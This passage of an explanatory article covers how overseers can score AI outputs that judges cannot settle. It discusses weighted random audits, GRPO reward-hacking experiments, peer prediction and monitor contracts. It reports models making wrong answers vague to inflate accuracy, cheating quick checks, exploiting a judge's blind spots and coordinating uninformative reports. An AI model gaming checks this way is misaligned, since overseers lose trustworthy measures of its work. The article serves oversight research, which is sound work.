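The earlier model gave 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and raised its measured accuracy to 75% by making 20 of the wrong ones too vague to judge. Suppose the overseer audits 10% of all the answers, and the audit can settle even the vague ones. On average, it covers six right answers and four wrong ones. Each counts ten times, so the estimate is 60 right answers out of 100, whether or not the model makes those 20 answers vague. The model gains nothing from being vague, because an answer's wording doesn't affect whether the overseer audits it.

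The drawback is noise, which grows as the audited share shrinks. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated accuracy in this example if the overseer decides randomly and independently whether to audit each answer.

| Share audited | Weight on each audited score | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 8 percentage points |
| 10% | 10 | 23 percentage points |
| 2% | 50 | 54 percentage points |

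The noise depends mainly on the number of audits. Auditing an average of 20 answers out of 100 gives a standard deviation of 15 points, and auditing 20 out of 1,000 gives 17. Auditing a small share of answers can therefore be enough over a long training run, but each update will be erratic.

The overseer can do fewer audits by trusting routine verdicts and auditing only a random sample of the voids. Each void gets a provisional score of, say, 0.5. An audit adds the difference between the correct score (0 for wrong, 1 for right) and 0.5, divided by the chance of an audit. If that chance is 10%, a void found wrong scores 0.5 − 0.5/0.1 = −4.5, and one found right scores 0.5 + 0.5/0.1 = 5.5. Wrong voids then average 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−4.5) = 0, and right ones average 1, the same as if the overseer had audited every void. This works only if the routine verdicts are sound.

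*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested audits in GRPO. The models could pass a quick check by cheating, and the researchers ran a reliable check on only some of the outputs that passed. They were looking for false passes rather than settling voids, but they also needed a few careful judgments to influence many outputs. Training began from models that were cheating on about a quarter of their outputs.

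The researchers audited 28% of passing outputs on the arithmetic game Countdown-Code. They first chose whole groups at random and scored each caught cheat −0.8, without weighting. The model was cheating on 50% of its outputs by the end. Cheating fell below 1% in all three runs when they instead audited individual outputs and weighted the correction, so that a caught cheat scored −5.94.

The weighted audits also made the models 6 to 12 points less accurate on new problems than an unweighted method that targeted particular groups. Auditing every passing output gave results within about two points of the targeted method, so noise seems a more likely cause of the loss than the goal of matching a full audit. Li and colleagues confirmed this for a second weighted method, which lost 8 to 11.5 points. In one run, changing how that method allocated its audits recovered most of the loss.

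GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also undo the weighting. In a group of eight, no advantage can fall below about −2.5, however large the penalty. A single extreme penalty also gives each of the other seven outputs an advantage of about +0.35, including any cheats that the audit missed. In a weighted run with this division, 19% of outputs were still cheats at the end.

The targeted method audits the groups with the fewest passing outputs, because an undetected cheat gains the most in those groups. In a group of 16, a single passing output has an advantage of 3.75, while each of twelve passing outputs would have about 0.56. On programming problems, a pass scored 3.5, a failure 0.5 and a caught cheat −2.5. Auditing a third of passing outputs nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps, but the same method failed when it audited only a tenth.

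The penalty mattered as much as the targeting. When a caught cheat scored the same as an ordinary failure, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left cheating at 46%. As with screening, catching cheats without scoring them below failures did too little to offset the rewards for undetected cheats. Targeting also gives up the fixed chance of an audit that protects against vagueness, since a vague answer in a group with many passes may never be audited.

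No method of choosing which answers to audit helps if the audit can't settle them. If a team of specialists can't judge the 20 vague answers either, a 10% audit finds on average six right answers, two wrong ones and two that remain unresolved. Dropping the unresolved two brings the estimate back to 75%. Li and colleagues note that a strong check with blind spots would push the model toward those blind spots. Random audits therefore protect only against answers that the routine judgment can't settle but the audit can.

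Human audits can take a lot of time. The screening experiments produced 51,200 outputs per run, so auditing 5% of them at half an hour each would take 1,280 hours.

### Scoring without settling the case

Peer prediction scores a report by comparing it with other reports instead of with the truth. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) gives a small example. A hidden state is equally likely to be 1 or 0, and each of two AI agents privately receives a high or low signal about it. If the state is 1, both signals are high. If it is 0, one agent, chosen at random, gets a low signal and the other gets a high one. An agent with a high signal therefore thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other's signal is also high. An agent with a low signal is certain that the other's is high.

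The overseer treats each agent's report as a forecast of the other agent's report and scores it with a quadratic rule, so no one needs to learn the state. If the other agent is honest, an agent with a high signal has an expected score of 5/9 for telling the truth and 1/3 for lying. With a low signal, the expected score is 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The overseer must know what each signal leads an agent to believe about the other agent, and different signals must lead to different beliefs. Rewards must also be large enough to outweigh the agents' other incentives. Even then, honest reporting is only one of the stable outcomes. If one agent always reports low and the other always reports high, neither gains by changing its report alone, and their reports carry no information.

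Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, adapted the idea to ordinary text. They show a language model two responses and ask whether both are about the same source. The score is the share of true pairs it recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs it recognises, minus one. If it recognises 80% of true pairs and 90% of mismatched ones, the score is 0.7. This could penalise vague summaries without anyone judging their accuracy. "The paper studies an important problem" fits almost any paper, so the model could hardly tell true pairs that include it from mismatched ones, and the score would be close to zero.

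When the researchers disguised bad responses, the measure still ranked a pair of faithful responses above a pair with one bad response 70% to 77% of the time. Language models asked to judge quality ranked the faithful pair higher 54% to 67% of the time. The theory guarantees that an agent can't raise its score just by distorting what it knows. But Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that agents might add shared details that help nobody. Two models with the same mistaken belief would also agree. These tests concern evaluation, and training might teach models to exploit both weaknesses.

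Some evidence comes from training. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used peer scores to choose which answers a model should learn to prefer. This recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive. In this method, another model supplies the probability of one agent's answer given another's, so the overseer doesn't need to know the agents' beliefs in advance.

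A related proposal, the self-resolving market, handles questions that no event will ever settle by paying traders according to other traders' forecasts. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, conclude that such a market rewards honesty only if the traders have a common prior, meaning they would agree if they had the same information. Suppose a trader believes a claim is 90% likely but expects the forecast that determines her payment to be 30% regardless. She then earns most by reporting 30%. A common prior is a demanding assumption for unresolved cases, where experts may disagree about what the evidence means as well as about the answer.

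An overseer might also know how a model tends to err without being able to judge any particular output. Bergemann and colleagues treat this as a contract problem. A strong AI knows the right action, a number between 0 and 1, but prefers one that is higher by a bias b. A weaker AI, the monitor, knows b but not the right action. If b is 0.3 and the monitor deducts 0.6 points per unit of action, the strong AI's best choice is exactly the right action, even though the monitor doesn't know what that is.

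The monitor may also be biased. Suppose its bias is 0.1, and the strong AI's is either 0.3 or zero. A monitor that sets rewards moves every action to 0.1 above the right one. A monitor that can only approve or reject leaves an unbiased AI's actions unchanged, but it also approves a biased AI's actions. The paper's formulas imply that the human should restrict the monitor to approving or rejecting actions if the strong AI has less than about a 9% chance of being biased. Between about 9% and 12%, the monitor should limit the range of actions, and above 12% it should set the rewards.

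The human can do better still by restricting the rewards that the monitor may choose. The allowed rewards give the strong AI an incentive to take an extreme action if the monitor misstates its bias. The monitor would lose more from that extreme action than it would gain from getting the action it prefers, so it reports truthfully and the strong AI takes the right action.

These results are theoretical and assume that the monitor measures the bias exactly, that the bias is a single number, and that both AIs respond perfectly to rewards. They apply better to a model that exaggerates its forecasts than to one that writes vaguely, because a vague answer gives the monitor no number to base the penalty on.

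### Making more cases judgeable

The remaining option is to help the overseer judge more cases, through debate or through assisted judging, in which another model points out flaws or supplies evidence. For example, Bergemann and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), who had a second model criticise an agent's work before a language model scored it. This reduced cheating during training.

Help can mislead a judge who gets it piecemeal. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh imagine someone choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice, who can learn that legumes are toxic and that boiling removes the toxins. Someone who uses the second fact only to decide whether the first is worth having, and then forgets it, will choose rice, although boiled legumes are better. The two researchers propose a procedure that keeps every fact available for the final choice. They have built a working version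 for information markets but describe their related method for scoring AI systems in training as imperfect.

Better judging reduces the number of unresolved cases but doesn't eliminate them. If help with judging raises the share of cases resolved from 60% to 90%, the overseer still has to drop, penalize or audit the other 10%, and training can still make such outputs more common. The table compares the treatments, including dropping for reference.

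| Treatment | Direction in which it pushes the model | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the void | Toward unjudgeable answers when a checkable one would probably score below the baseline | The model's wording affects what the overseer can judge, and failures go void more often than successes |
| Force a verdict | Toward whatever wins the judge's approval | The judge's errors favour something the model can learn to produce |
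| Score the void zero or penalise it | Toward work that is easy to check, or toward "I don't know" if that costs less | The best work is often hard to check, or the penalty is too large for the model's accuracy |
| Charge more as checking gets harder | Toward versions of the same work that are easier to check | Nothing measurable changes before an answer becomes unjudgeable |
| Audit at random and weight the results | Toward work that would pass a thorough judgment | The audit cannot settle the case, or there are too few audits to overcome the noise |
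| Peer prediction | Toward reports that match what honest peers would say | Peers share the same errors or coordinate their reports |
| Self-resolving market | Toward the forecasts that traders expect from others | Traders interpret the same evidence differently |
| Let a monitor correct a known bias | Toward the action that the monitor prefers | The monitor misjudges the bias, or the fault is not a measurable bias |
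| Debate or assisted judging | Toward arguments that a judge with help can follow | The case is still unjudgeable, or the help leaves out something important |
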